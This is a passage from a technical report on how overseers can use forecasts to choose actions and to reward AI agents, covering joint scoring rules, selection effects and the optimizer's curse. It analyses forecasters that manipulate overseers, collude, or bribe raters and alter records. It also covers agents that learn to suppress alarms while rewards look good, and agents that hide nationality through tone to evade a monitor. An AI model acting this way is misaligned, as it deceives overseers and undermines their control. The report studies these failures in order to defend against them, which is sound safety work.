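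With two outcomes, an overseer who knows L can design a score that makes this error as small as they like. But the score then penalizes errors much more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on it might forecast well near 67 percent and badly near 50. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 random straight-line relationships, the average distance between the highest-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, roughly the result of overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by 7. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already found in a two-outcome model that strictly proper scores fail to deter manipulation, and constructed a simple class of scores that does.

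If training repeatedly fits the next forecast to the outcomes that followed the last one, without rewarding the model for changing those outcomes, it converges to a fixed point under suitable conditions. In the bank example, a model whose first forecast is below 60 percent settles at 10 percent, and one that starts above 60 settles at 90. Both final forecasts are accurate, but the bank's chances depend on where training began.

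### Why conditioning is not enough

As in the Covid-19 example, the overseer can avoid this problem by asking for a separate forecast for each possible response, but the forecaster can then influence which response the overseer chooses. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) illustrates both problems with an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of death exceeds 70 percent. For one type of patient, the real chance of death is 90 percent with ordinary care and 20 percent with extra care.

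A forecaster asked for a single number minimizes its expected Brier loss by forecasting exactly 70 percent. The patient then gets ordinary care, and the expected loss is 0.13. Any higher forecast would trigger extra care and raise the expected loss to at least 0.41. If the unit instead asks for one forecast per treatment, it chooses extra care when the forecaster is honest, and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.16. If the forecaster falsely claims that 95 percent of patients die with extra care, the unit chooses ordinary care and the forecaster's expected loss can fall to 0.09.

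### Each forecaster's score minus the other's

Under Hudson's joint scoring rule, two forecasters each predict the outcome of every action. The overseer takes an action, sees the result, and rewards each forecaster with its own score for that action minus the other's, so the rewards add up to zero. With more forecasters, each receives its own score minus the others' average score.

Suppose the real chance of death under the chosen treatment is q, and the forecasters report p₁ and p₂. Their expected Brier losses are q(1 − q) + (p₁ − q)² and q(1 − q) + (p₂ − q)². Subtracting the first from the second gives the first forecaster's expected payment:

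(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)²

The term q(1 − q), which made predictable actions attractive, cancels. If both forecasters are honest, each expects a score of zero whether the unit chooses ordinary care or extra care, so neither has a reason to prefer one choice over the other.

When the forecasters disagree about an action, the overseer in Hudson's main version judges that action by the more favorable forecast. The table shows what happens in the intensive care unit when both forecasters know the real risks and report 90 percent for ordinary care.

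| First forecast for extra care | Second forecast for extra care | Treatment chosen | First forecaster's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Extra care | 0 |
| 95% | 20% | Extra care | −0.56 |
| 95% | 95% | Ordinary care | 0 |
| 20% | 95% | Extra care | +0.56 |

A forecaster who lies alone can't stop the unit from choosing extra care, and scores worse for lying. If both lie, the unit chooses ordinary care, but either forecaster could then earn 0.56 by telling the truth. Exaggeration fails in a similar way. If both claim that only 10 percent of patients die with ordinary care, the unit chooses it. One of them can then correct its forecast to 90 percent and expect to gain 0.64, while the unit still chooses ordinary care because it believes the other forecaster.

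### What the theorems guarantee

Hudson's theorems describe equilibria, in which no forecaster can gain by changing its own reports while the others keep theirs. The main theorem assumes at least two forecasters, who all know the true probability of every outcome under every action. The base score must be strictly proper and symmetric. The overseer must be able to rank any two sets of outcome probabilities consistently, and must judge each action by its most favourable forecast. Under these assumptions, the overseer in every equilibrium takes the action it would have chosen if it had known the true probabilities, and every forecast for that action is accurate. Honest reporting about every action is always an equilibrium.

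Scoring forecasters against each other avoids Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result for a single forecaster. An overseer that doesn't want to ignore the less favourable of two forecasts can average them, as long as its preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition that expected-utility maximisers meet. With three or more forecasters, averaging can fail because if they all understate how good the best action is, one honest report may not raise the average enough for the overseer to choose it. Hudson's 2024 draft of *Joint Scoring Rules* gets round this either by letting groups of forecasters change their reports together or by occasionally leaving a randomly chosen forecaster out of the average.

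Forecasts for rejected actions can still be wrong in equilibrium, but only within limits. Suppose the overseer is choosing among the coding agent's three patches, with outage risks of 12, 9 and 20 percent. The second patch wins. If one forecaster puts the third patch at 40 percent, the other can claim a risk just below 9 percent and get that patch merged. The rival's forecast is then wrong by 11 points, but it beats one that is wrong by 20. Under the Brier score, an equilibrium forecast for a rejected patch can therefore be off by no more than the difference between its real risk and the winner's:

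| Patch | Real risk | Possible equilibrium forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12% | 9–15% |
| Second (merged) | 9% | 9% |
| Third | 20% | 9–31% |

Forecasts are fairly accurate for patches that are close competitors, while the forecast for a terrible patch could be almost anything. Neither forecaster gains by being inaccurate within these limits, but an overseer who used the forecasts as rewards could give the third patch any reward from 0.69 to 0.91.

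One remedy is for the overseer to take an action on which the forecasters disagree whenever there is one. Hudson proves that honesty about every action is then the only equilibrium, and that the overseer still takes its preferred action. But even tiny errors produce disagreements, so with noisy forecasts the overseer would choose more or less at random.

Another theorem shows that this is essentially the only symmetric form of payment that can provide the guarantee for every consistent ranking the overseer might have. Each forecaster must receive its own score minus the average of the others' scores, though the overseer may add an amount that depends only on the other forecasters' reports. Hudson's post *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* notes that the theorem requires honesty to be strictly best once the action is fixed. Without this condition, an overseer could change the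 payments outside equilibrium and keep the guarantee. The theorem doesn't cover decision scoring rules, which pay for a recommendation, because they treat good and bad outcomes differently.

### Adding a limited lottery

The theorems extend to an overseer who chooses partly at random, using a lottery that can exclude actions that look too dangerous. The lottery must meet three conditions: making an action look better must not remove it, making one action look worse must not remove another, and changing an action's forecast must not affect the other actions' chances while that action stays excluded. If the overseer also judges each action by its most favourable forecast, then in equilibrium the forecasts for every action in the lottery are accurate, and each action is as likely to be chosen as it would be if the overseer knew the truth.

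For instance, the overseer could exclude patches with a forecast outage risk above 25 percent, merge the best of the rest 98 percent of the time, and split the remaining 2 percent among the others. The three patches would qualify, but the fourth, with its 95 percent risk, would not. The overall risk of an outage would be 9.1 percent, compared with 9 percent for the best patch alone and 10 percent when Chen and colleagues' method also gave the fourth patch a 1 percent chance of being merged. Hudson's method also avoids dividing scores by small probabilities, because honest forecasters expect a score of zero from every action. However, it assumes that the forecasters have the same beliefs, which Chen and colleagues' method does not.

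The overseer also has to describe the actions in enough detail. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, the forecasts can still influence what they order. Detailed descriptions can distinguish an enormous number of actions, but the overseer doesn't need forecasts for all of them at once. It can divide them into two groups, ask what would happen if it continued the search within each group, and repeat this with the better group. For 1,000 possible actions, this takes about ten rounds.

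### The toy experiments

Hudson tested joint scoring in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network set the true outcome probabilities. The simulated overseer had randomly generated preferences and chose actions by softmax, which favours those with higher expected utility but gives every action some chance of being chosen.

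The forecasting models learned from a logarithmic score. Hudson let the training algorithm calculate how a change in the forecasts would alter the overseer's choice, so that a model could easily learn to manipulate it. The first experiment compared three kinds of training:

- an ordinary score, with no attempt to prevent manipulation
- a joint score against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts
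- a joint score between two different forecasts from the same model, produced by dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network

With the ordinary score, the models became the most accurate about the actions the overseer took, because they steered it towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the overseer's utility levelled off. Manipulation also reinforced itself, because as a model's forecast for an action got worse, the model gained more by keeping the overseer from choosing it and had less chance to learn from the result. Under both joint scores, accuracy across all actions and the overseer's utility kept rising. The differences from the ordinary score were statistically significant.

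The second experiment began with models that had already learned to manipulate. Hudson compared the two joint scores with a simpler remedy, which stopped the training algorithm from accounting for the forecast's effect on the choice. Joint scoring against an identical copy worked about as well as the simpler remedy. The dropout version reduced manipulation faster and further, and produced higher accuracy and utility. Its advantage was statistically significant over the simpler remedy but not over the identical copy. The results changed little when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the Brier score, sampled more than two forecasters, or excluded actions with below-median expected utility.

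The match between the identical copy and the simpler remedy follows almost directly from the algebra. When two forecasts are the same, their scores differ by zero whatever the overseer chooses, so the training algorithm can't increase the reward by changing that choice. A developer who can prevent training from exploiting the forecast's effect on the choice gets the same benefit without joint scoring. Joint scoring should matter more for a model that works out for itself which reports will score well, because changing the training algorithm in this way would not stop it. These experiments did not include such a model, and Hudson doubts that experiments on current models can reveal much about goal-directed ones.

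### Forecasters who know different things

Joint scoring depends on each forecaster being a good check on the other. Suppose the second forecaster in the intensive care unit has no information and reports a 50 percent chance of death for both treatments, and the unit averages the forecasts. If the first forecaster is honest, the averages are 35 percent for extra care and 70 percent for ordinary care, so the unit chooses extra care. The first forecaster's expected payment is (0.5 − 0.2)², or 0.09. If it instead claims a 95 percent chance of death with extra care, the average for extra care rises to 72.5 percent, the unit chooses ordinary care, and the expected payment rises to (0.5 − 0.9)², or 0.16. The first forecaster therefore gains by steering the unit toward the treatment its rival is most wrong about, even though more patients die as a result.

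Private information also brings back the selection effect. Suppose one forecaster has seen the senior engineer's review of a patch and knows whether its outage risk is 4 or 36 percent. The other knows only that the two are equally likely, so it estimates 20 percent. Keeping the old code carries a known risk of 10 percent, and the overseer uses the more favourable forecast for each option. If the uninformed forecaster reports anything above 10 percent, the overseer merges the patch only when the informed one reports 4 percent. The uninformed forecast is therefore scored only when the real risk is 4 percent. Its best report is just above 10 percent, which loses less than an honest 20 percent because it is closer to 4, but is still too high to cause the merge by itself.

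The decision turns out well here, but the uninformed forecast has moved 10 points away from what the forecaster believes. Hudson points out that, in general, forecasters have an incentive to predict the outcome given that the action is chosen, and the choice reveals what others reported. Hudson spent much of the project looking for a rule that would make honesty optimal when forecasters have private information, but became sceptical that one exists. Hudson conjectures that letting forecasters revise public forecasts several times might bring their beliefs together, but they could mislead each other in the early rounds to gain later.

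### Two copies of one model

Using two copies of the same model is an obvious way to give both forecasters the same information. But a copy may reason that the other will report whatever it reports. In the intensive care example, it would then compare both telling the truth with both claiming 95 percent, and expect a reward of zero either way. It would see no way to get the 0.56 reward for being the only honest one. Hudson's argument requires each copy to treat the other's report as fixed, as causal decision theory recommends. Ensuring that a model reasons this way, and continues to, remains an open problem.

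Forecasters can't collude to raise their combined score, because it is always zero, but they could collude for some other reason, such as a shared preference for ordinary care. Even a slight preference could be enough, because lying together doesn't lower either forecaster's score as long as both keep to the agreement. Two copies of the same forecaster would be better matched in knowledge than two different forecasters, but they would also be likely to share such a preference, which makes collusion more likely.

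A forecaster that can act in the world can also win by changing the outcome it is predicting. A commenter on Hudson's post imagined a forecaster that bribes the expected winner of an election to withdraw and bets on the opponent. Hudson agreed that joint scoring would not prevent this, and he relies on the models being unable to do anything but make predictions.

### Mistakes that both forecasters share

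Joint scoring rewards a forecaster for being more accurate than its rival, so it doesn't expose an error that both make. For example, if both forecasters learned from hospital records in which doctors reserved extra care for the sickest patients, both might conclude that extra care raises the risk of death. The hospital unit would then choose ordinary care, both forecasters would receive zero, and nobody would discover what extra care could have done. A forecaster who understood the effect of extra care could earn money by reporting it, but the payments don't help if neither forecaster understands it.

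Joint scoring may reward even perfectly informed forecasters for reporting the wrong quantity. Boeken and colleagues point out that conditional forecasts used to choose actions must be forecasts of causal effects. This holds in their setting because they assume that nothing influences both the action and the outcome, but the engineer's private review violates that assumption. If one forecaster reports 12 percent, the outage risk of patches the overseer merges after the review, and the other reports the causal figure of 20 percent, the second expects to lose 0.0064 on each merged patch. Joint scoring removes a reason for forecasters to steer the overseer, but it still rewards them for predicting what happens in the cases the overseer selects.

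### One forecaster to choose and another to predict

When Hudson first proposed the method, Caspar Oesterheld asked what it offered over the simpler option of rewarding one forecaster for a recommendation and another for predicting its result. Each forecaster would have a reason to be honest about its own task, even if the two had different information.

Hudson replied that rewarding the first forecaster this way requires specifying the overseer's utility function. If people could specify what they wanted that well, they could train an AI system to pursue it directly. Under joint scoring, the overseer has to compare the forecasts and choose, but it rewards forecasters only for accuracy.

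Oesterheld was not convinced, because joint scoring requires the overseer to compare whole probability distributions, which are enormous in realistic cases, while a decision scoring rule only requires rating the outcome that occurs. Comparing distributions could be harder and could give forecasters more opportunities to mislead. Hudson thought it safer for a person to choose after seeing the distributions than to let a stated utility function effectively determine the choice. Oesterheld answered that an overseer using a decision scoring rule could look at the distributions too. He conceded what he considered a minor advantage, that joint scoring also works for overseers who don't maximise expected utility. Such an overseer might reject any patch with more than a 1 percent chance of deleting customer records, whatever its benefits.

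In the later post, Hudson makes the stronger point that a forecaster whose payment depends on a later rating can gain by bribing or threatening the rater. A forecaster paid for its recommendation could similarly gain by altering the record of outages. Under joint scoring, two forecasters who both reported a 9 percent risk earn zero whatever the record shows, although a forecaster that planned to alter the record could change its forecast first. Oesterheld's arrangement has weaker requirements than joint scoring for the payment service, where an outage is easy to recognise and the forecasters may know different things. Joint scoring is more attractive when the overseer can recognise a better prospect but can't reliably quantify the result.

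## Forecasts as the reward for an AI agent's actions

An honest and accurate forecaster can still give an AI agent the wrong reward, because its forecast reflects the agent's reasons for acting as well as the effect of the action. If the agent usually acts because it has evidence that things are going badly, training on the forecast discourages it from acting when doing so would help most.

### One turn of the training loop

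Suppose the company also has an AI agent that monitors the payment service. The agent reads error messages and traffic figures, then either raises an alarm, which brings in an engineer, or stays silent. An outage can take days to develop, so the overseer trains the agent on forecasts instead of outcomes. One turn of the loop has four steps:

1. The agent receives a situation and chooses an action.
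2. The forecaster receives a record of the case, including the action, and predicts the chance of an outage.
3. The overseer gives the agent a reward of 1 minus that chance.
4. The training algorithm makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that earned above-average rewards.

The forecaster is a model that the overseer trained on logs of the actions and outcomes in the agent's past cases. Training minimised its Brier loss, so it learned how often an outage followed each action among cases that looked alike to it. It stays fixed while the agent learns, and it has no incentive to steer the agent.

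### How the agent learns to stay silent

In this invented example, a service has a hidden fault in 10 percent of cases. The agent raises an alarm in 90 percent of faulty cases and 5 percent of healthy ones. A fault leads to an outage 80 percent of the time without an alarm and 30 percent of the time with one. Healthy services have an outage 1 percent of the time, with or without an alarm. The forecaster's record shows whether there was an alarm but not whether there was a fault.

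In 1,000 cases, the logs should contain:

| | Cases | Expected outages |
|---|---|---|
| Fault, alarm | 90 | 27.00 |
| No fault, alarm | 45 | 0.45 |
| Fault, silence | 10 | 8.00 |
| No fault, silence | 855 | 8.55 |

Outages occur in 20.3 percent of the 135 cases with an alarm (27.45 outages) and 1.9 percent of the 865 cases without one (16.55 outages). The forecaster learns these two rates, and they are correct. The agent therefore gets a reward of 0.80 for raising an alarm and 0.98 for staying silent.

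If the overseer imposed an alarm in all 1,000 cases, there would be 30 outages among the faulty services and 9 among the healthy ones, a rate of 3.9 percent. If it imposed silence, there would be 80 outages among the faulty services and 9 among the healthy ones, a rate of 8.9 percent. An alarm therefore more than halves the risk, but the forecasts make it look ten times as dangerous as silence. The covariance formula gives the same 16.4-point gap between 20.3 and 3.9 percent. The gap arises because the agent mostly raises alarms when an outage is already likely.

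The agent earns a higher reward for staying silent than for raising an alarm, whatever it has seen, so training makes alarms rarer in both faulty and healthy cases. By the time the alarms have stopped, the average forecast risk has fallen from 4.4 to 1.9 percent, while the real outage rate has risen from 4.4 to 8.9 percent. An overseer watching the rewards would see only the first change and think that training had gone well.

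Retraining the forecaster on fresh logs does not necessarily help. Suppose the agent has halved its alarm rates, to 45 percent of faulty cases and 2.5 percent of healthy ones. Two-thirds of its alarms still come from faulty services, so the forecast after an alarm remains 20.3 percent. The forecast after silence rises to 5.7 percent because more faults now go unreported, and it approaches 8.9 percent as alarms disappear, still well below 20.3. The ranking would reverse only if the remaining alarms became much less closely related to faults. If the agent raised them at random, the retrained forecasts would match the causal figures of 3.9 percent after an alarm and 8.9 percent after silence.

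### Models that treat actions as evidence

The same mistake can occur without a separate reward, when a model learns from someone else's decisions and then makes its own. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analysed it in *Shaking the foundations* for sequence models, such as language models, which predict the next item in a sequence. In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens it. A model trained on the expert's choices, but not told where the prize was, correctly learns that the chosen box always contains the prize.

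Now the model has to choose a box. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks one at random. If it then treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in that box, although the real chance is one half. In this report's notation, P(prize | box 1) is 1 and P(prize | do(box 1)) is 1/2.

Ortega and his colleagues also simulated a game with five slot-machine arms, the best of which paid out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The imagined expert chose the best arm 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time. They had the model of this expert play 20 rounds without being told which arm was best. When the model treated its own earlier choices as evidence about the best arm, it tended to repeat them, and in two of the three runs shown it settled mainly on a poor arm. When it learned only from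 the payouts, it chose the best arm in at least four of the last five rounds in all three runs. These short runs illustrate the mechanism but give little evidence of how serious it is in large models. Ortega and his colleagues expected little harm where a model's observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

More logs of the same kind do not solve the problem, because even if they contained every possible sequence of choices and results, the hidden information would still have influenced the expert's choices. The proposed remedy is to keep the expert available during training. The model acts, the expert says what it would have done at that point, and training compares the model's prediction with the expert's answer. Ortega and his colleagues considered it an open problem to do this from recorded demonstrations alone, which are all the alarm forecaster has.

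An overseer might try to avoid the problem by asking a model which action usually goes with a good outcome. In the alarm example, the agent raised an alarm in 11 percent of the cases without an outage and 62 percent of the cases with one. A model that imitated the successful cases would therefore raise fewer alarms than the original agent. But wanting a good outcome is not evidence that the service is healthy. Ortega and his colleagues make the same objection to methods that choose actions by conditioning on a desired goal.

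Users sometimes want a model to infer hidden causes. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) propose getting useful work from language models by giving them carefully chosen observations and asking what would follow. They point out that such a condition also changes what the model infers about the past. If we learn that someone will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we can infer that it was probably there yesterday.

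This becomes dangerous when the condition is an extraordinarily good result. An exceptionally strong chess game would have suggested a great human player in 1990 and a computer in 2022. Similarly, a model conditioned on a brilliant solution to an AI safety problem may treat a powerful AI system as the likely author, possibly one trying to deceive its readers, and then imitate that system. Hubinger and colleagues suggest narrowing down the possible causes by adding observations, such as a document's date and source. They also stress that a user can condition only on what a model could observe. A forecast given "no outage in the log" therefore includes cases in which someone removed an outage from the log.

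### Showing the forecaster what the agent saw

Adding the right observation solves the alarm problem completely. If the forecaster's record shows whether the service has a fault, the forecasts and rewards become:

| | Outage forecast after an alarm | Outage forecast after silence | Reward for an alarm | Reward for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 30% | 80% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| No fault | 1% | 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

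Among faulty services, the only difference between those for which the agent raised an alarm and the rest is the alarm itself. The agent's choice therefore gives the forecaster no further information, and the conditional and causal forecasts are the same. The agent now learns to report every fault, which lowers the outage rate to 3.9 percent. It has no reason to avoid false alarms unless the overseer deducts a small amount from its reward for each alarm.

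A partial view may not be enough. Suppose the forecaster can see a warning light that comes on in 80 percent of faulty cases and 10 percent of healthy ones. Within each kind of case, the light is independent of what the agent does. When the light is on, the forecasts are 28 percent after an alarm and 8 percent after silence. When it is off, they are 10 percent and 1 percent. Either way, the agent still earns more by staying silent. With these numbers, an alarm would earn more only if the forecaster were at least about 85 percent sure of a fault before learning what the agent did. With the light on, the forecaster is only 47 percent sure.

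An overseer can show the forecaster more of an AI agent's situation than of a human expert's, because a computer can store everything the agent receives. The record has to include any notes the agent keeps from earlier cases and any messages from other agents. If the record is complete, any remaining variation in the agent's choice comes from the random numbers it uses to select an action. But older logs may come from human operators who acted on information that nobody recorded, such as a phone call.

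Even a complete record may be of little use if the forecaster can't interpret it. An agent might recognise a fault from a faint pattern in 10,000 lines of error messages. A forecaster that receives the same lines but misses the pattern still has to use the alarm as evidence of a fault. The forecaster is especially likely to miss the pattern if the agent is more capable than it is, which is also when an overseer most needs help judging the agent's actions.

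The overseer can remove the bias without showing the forecaster the fault by applying inverse-probability weighting to the logs. This uses the probability with which the agent chose each action, which training systems for AI agents can record. The agent raised an alarm with probability 0.9 in faulty cases and 0.05 in healthy ones, so the 90 faulty cases with an alarm count as 100 and the 45 healthy ones as 900. The weighted number of outages is 27/0.9 + 0.45/0.05 = 39 in 1,000, which gives the causal risk of 3.9 percent.

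This weighting works for a choice between an alarm and silence. It is much harder for a patch, because the agent writes a patch as thousands of small pieces of text, and the probability of that exact patch is tiny. Weighting also fails if the agent never raises an alarm in some kinds of case, and it can't be used for human decisions, because nobody knows their probabilities.

### Simulating the consequences

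An overseer could also simulate the consequences of each action and base the reward on the result. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this for chatbots that give advice. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a chatbot according to how people rate its answers. If people rate a shopping assistant before using the product, the assistant can earn high ratings by claiming that the product has features it lacks.

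In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, a second model simulates what the customer does next and whether the purchase meets the customer's needs. An evaluator rates the chatbot only after seeing this simulated result. The researchers tested the trained chatbots with 200 people in shopping tasks, scoring each decision from −1, for buying something unsuitable, to 1, for buying the cheapest suitable item.

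| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

To stop the chatbot from earning rewards by distorting expectations, Liang and colleagues keep the simulated facts independent of what it says, for example by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The same separation would help with selection. If the simulator generates the presence or absence of a fault before it receives the alarm, 10 percent of cases will have a fault under either action. If it also has correct information about how alarms affect faulty services, it gives outage risks of 3.9 and 8.9 percent. Those are causal forecasts, because the alarm no longer changes the estimated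 chance of a fault.

But if the simulator learns the effect of an alarm from logs that do not show faults, the bias returns. The simulator also averages over situations that the agent can tell apart. Suppose 0.06 is deducted from the agent's reward for each alarm, to discourage false ones. The average reward is then 0.901 for an alarm and 0.911 for silence, so the agent learns to stay silent even when it sees a fault. With separate forecasts for the two situations, the reward in a faulty case is 0.64 for an alarm and 0.20 for silence, and in a healthy case it is 0.93 for an alarm and 0.99 for silence. The agent then raises alarms only for faults. A good reward therefore has to reflect the causal effect of the action in the situation the agent faced.

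In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) are wary of rewards based on outcomes, even simulated ones. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, rewards each step for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later. The training algorithm gives the step no credit for rewards the agent earns afterwards. The researchers suggest the overseer's approval could come from a prediction market or an entire research project, as long as it doesn't use the actual outcome of the agent's action.

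One of their experiments shows why. An agent rewrites a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then uses the rewritten text to accept or reject it. In the invented data, nationality predicts the right answer perfectly, and a monitor penalizes any mention of it. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. Under MONA, the agent didn't learn to do this, and its score stayed close to the best possible without knowing the nationality. But the hidden signals returned when the researchers based the approval on what a frozen copy of the decision-making model did with the rewritten text.

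Farquhar and colleagues treat this result as evidence against feedback from simulated outcomes, and they cite the work of Liang and his colleagues as an example of such feedback. The comparison is only partly fair, because the frozen model in the loan experiment read the agent's text, while the simulator of facts in the shopping experiment does not need the chatbot's text. But the simulated customer does read that text, so a chatbot might still learn to exploit the customer's mistakes.

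MONA doesn't correct a selection effect. The monitoring agent chooses silence and earns the higher reward in a single step, so it would learn the same thing if training ignored all later rewards. Farquhar and his colleagues say that MONA cannot prevent an agent from exploiting errors in the reward for a single step. In a simple grid game, they found that an agent could still learn the intended behavior when they added random noise to the overseer's foresight, although with more noise it had to consider rewards further into the future. A selection effect is harder to tolerate than random noise because it makes the same action look worse every time.

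### Learning causes instead of frequencies

Another approach is to train the forecaster to explain its data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would make predictions without pursuing goals of its own. One part generates causal theories and weights them by how simple they are and how well they fit the evidence. Another part answers questions by averaging over those theories. An overseer could use the system as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the probability is too high.

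The later design, from *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), compares the harm expected from an action with the harm expected from abstaining. It measures both in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm, and withholds the action if the difference exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and silence counts as abstaining. With the conditional forecasts of 20.3 percent for the alarm and 1.9 percent for silence, the difference is 2.6, so the guardrail would block the alarm. With the causal forecasts of 3.9 and 8.9 percent, the difference is −0.9, so the guardrail would allow it.

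Both papers correctly focus on the harm that an action would cause. The 2026 design also labels statements by their origin, so that its training data distinguish "an agent reported a fault" from "there was a fault". But a report from a reliable agent is still evidence of a fault, so the overseer also has to specify that the alarm comes from outside. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) makes a similar point about the system's own forecasts. Conditioning on a forecast and imposing it give different answers only if the system models the process that produces its forecasts. They give the same answer if someone supplies a hypothetical forecast from outside.

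Even when a forecaster is asked the right question, the data may not be enough to answer it. Two theories fit the alarm logs equally well. In the first, alarms respond to hidden faults and reduce the risk of an outage. In the second, alarms are unrelated to faults and cause outages themselves, perhaps because engineers respond by restarting the service. Under the second theory, the causal risks are 20.3 percent with an alarm and 1.9 percent without. A forecaster that gives the theories equal weight would predict a risk of 12.1 percent for an imposed alarm and 5.4 percent for imposed silence, so silence would still earn the higher reward. For alarms to earn more, the forecaster would have to give the first theory a weight of at least 79 percent.

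More logs of the same kind would leave the weights unchanged. The forecaster could learn from a manual that explains what triggers an alarm, or from a few alarms raised at random. A Bayesian forecaster can at least represent its uncertainty between the two theories, but one trained only on frequencies does not. Bengio and colleagues accept in the 2026 paper that even an ideal forecaster can be mistaken if its data or initial assumptions are poor.

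None of these works measures how much selection distorts a reward learned from real logs. The slot-machine game shows the mistake in a model's choices, the loan and shopping experiments test other faults, and the two Scientist AI papers contain only theoretical arguments. The alarm example shows that selection can distort a reward enough to reverse it, but not how often that would happen.

### Actions without recorded outcomes

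Forecasts can mislead an agent even if nothing hidden influences its choices. Suppose the overseer merges every patch of up to 200 lines and rejects every longer one. The forecaster can see each patch's length, so the rule creates no selection effect, and its forecasts for short patches can capture the causal effect of merging them. But it has never seen the result of merging a 2,000-line patch. A model in which the risk levels off at 5 percent after 200 lines fits the logs as well as one in which the risk climbs to 60 percent.

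Boeken and colleagues call a forecast counterfactually correct if it is right about the actions that cannot occur. A forecaster can be perfectly accurate about short patches and still not be counterfactually correct. If the forecaster happens to assume that the risk levels off, an agent in training gets 0.95 for a very long patch, so the reward does not teach it to keep its patches short.

Merging a few long patches would show which model is right. Collecting more data in the same way would not help with the alarm logs, which already contain plenty of cases with an alarm. It would only make the forecaster more confident in the 20.3 percent.

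### The optimizer's curse

An overseer who picks the most favorable of many forecasts tends to pick one that is too optimistic. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It can occur even if the forecaster sees everything the agent saw and its forecasts are right on average for each action.

Suppose an agent proposes several patches that each have a real outage risk of 10 percent. The forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The lowest forecast will then be, on average:

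| Number of patches | Average of the lowest forecast | Real risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 10% |
| 10 | 5.4% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 10% |

The patches the overseer merges will cause more outages than it expected. This is the optimizer's curse, not a selection effect, because a conditional forecast can be right on average about the actions that go ahead. Training makes the curse worse because it effectively searches a huge number of possible actions and makes those with overoptimistic forecasts more common.

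The usual correction is to move each forecast towards the average for similar actions. If real risks also vary around 10 percent with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best estimate for a patch with an initial forecast of 4 percent is 7 percent, because on average half of the gap is forecast error. An overseer who chooses among such corrected forecasts won't be disappointed on average. But the correction assumes that new patches resemble the old ones, and an agent in training may start to write patches that the forecaster consistently misjudges.

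Bengio and colleagues warn of this risk in their 2025 paper, writing that an overconfident model lets an agent discover "false treasures" that exist in the model but not in reality. They propose averaging over every plausible theory instead of relying on one. If one theory gives a patch a 2 percent risk and an equally plausible theory gives it 40 percent, the forecast should be 21 percent, so the agent gains much less from finding a patch that is safe under only one theory. Averaging protects the overseer only when some plausible theory predicts the danger. Bengio and colleagues add that researchers have so far tried the necessary methods only on narrow problems with short theories.

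### A forecaster that learns while the agent does

The forecaster in the training loop had no incentive to mislead because the overseer trained it on old logs and then left it fixed. If the overseer keeps rewarding it for accuracy on the actions that go ahead, it may learn to steer the agent towards predictable outcomes, as a forecaster did in the choice among patches. This can happen without any planning, because forecasts that happen to lead to more predictable cases score better and training reinforces them.

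Such manipulation doesn't always harm the overseer much. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) report in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* that the decisions in their simulations were often surprisingly good even when the forecasters had learned to manipulate them.

The 2026 design for Scientist AI tries to remove the incentive by requiring "consequence-invariant training". The training process may use a fixed dataset, but it may not favour a forecaster because of what happened after someone used its forecasts. This also rules out a loop in which the forecaster's own output generates its next training examples. Bengio and colleagues argue that a forecaster trained this way is unlikely to develop a systematic tendency to mislead, because nothing in its training rewards it for influencing events.

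The requirement doesn't cover how the agent in the logs chose its actions, so a forecaster that meets it can still learn that alarms tend to accompany outages. The forecasts also go out of date when they are used to reward the agent, because its behavior changes. The forecast of a 1.9 percent risk after silence was accurate when the agent reported nine in ten faults, but it is far too low once the agent stops reporting them. The overseer then has to collect new logs from the changed agent.

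## Choosing a design and testing it for selection effects

An overseer has to deal with two possible faults in the scheme. The forecasts may estimate the wrong quantity, and the forecaster may have a reason to mislead. Each remedy works only if the overseer can observe, do or quantify certain things, so the right design depends on the decision. The overseer should then test the design, because selection effects don't show up in the records that overseers usually check.

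### Five questions

1. Can the overseer show the forecaster everything that influenced the choice, including the agent's notes and any private review? If it can, and the forecaster understands what it sees, the conditional and causal forecasts are the same. A forecaster that the overseer trained on old logs and then froze also gains nothing by steering, so an ordinary score is enough for actions that the logs cover.
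2. Can the overseer safely execute some actions at random? If so, weighted scores correct the selection effect even when the record is incomplete, and they remove the incentive to steer. The rate has to be high enough to provide a useful sample and low enough that the overseer can afford the bad actions it will sometimes take.
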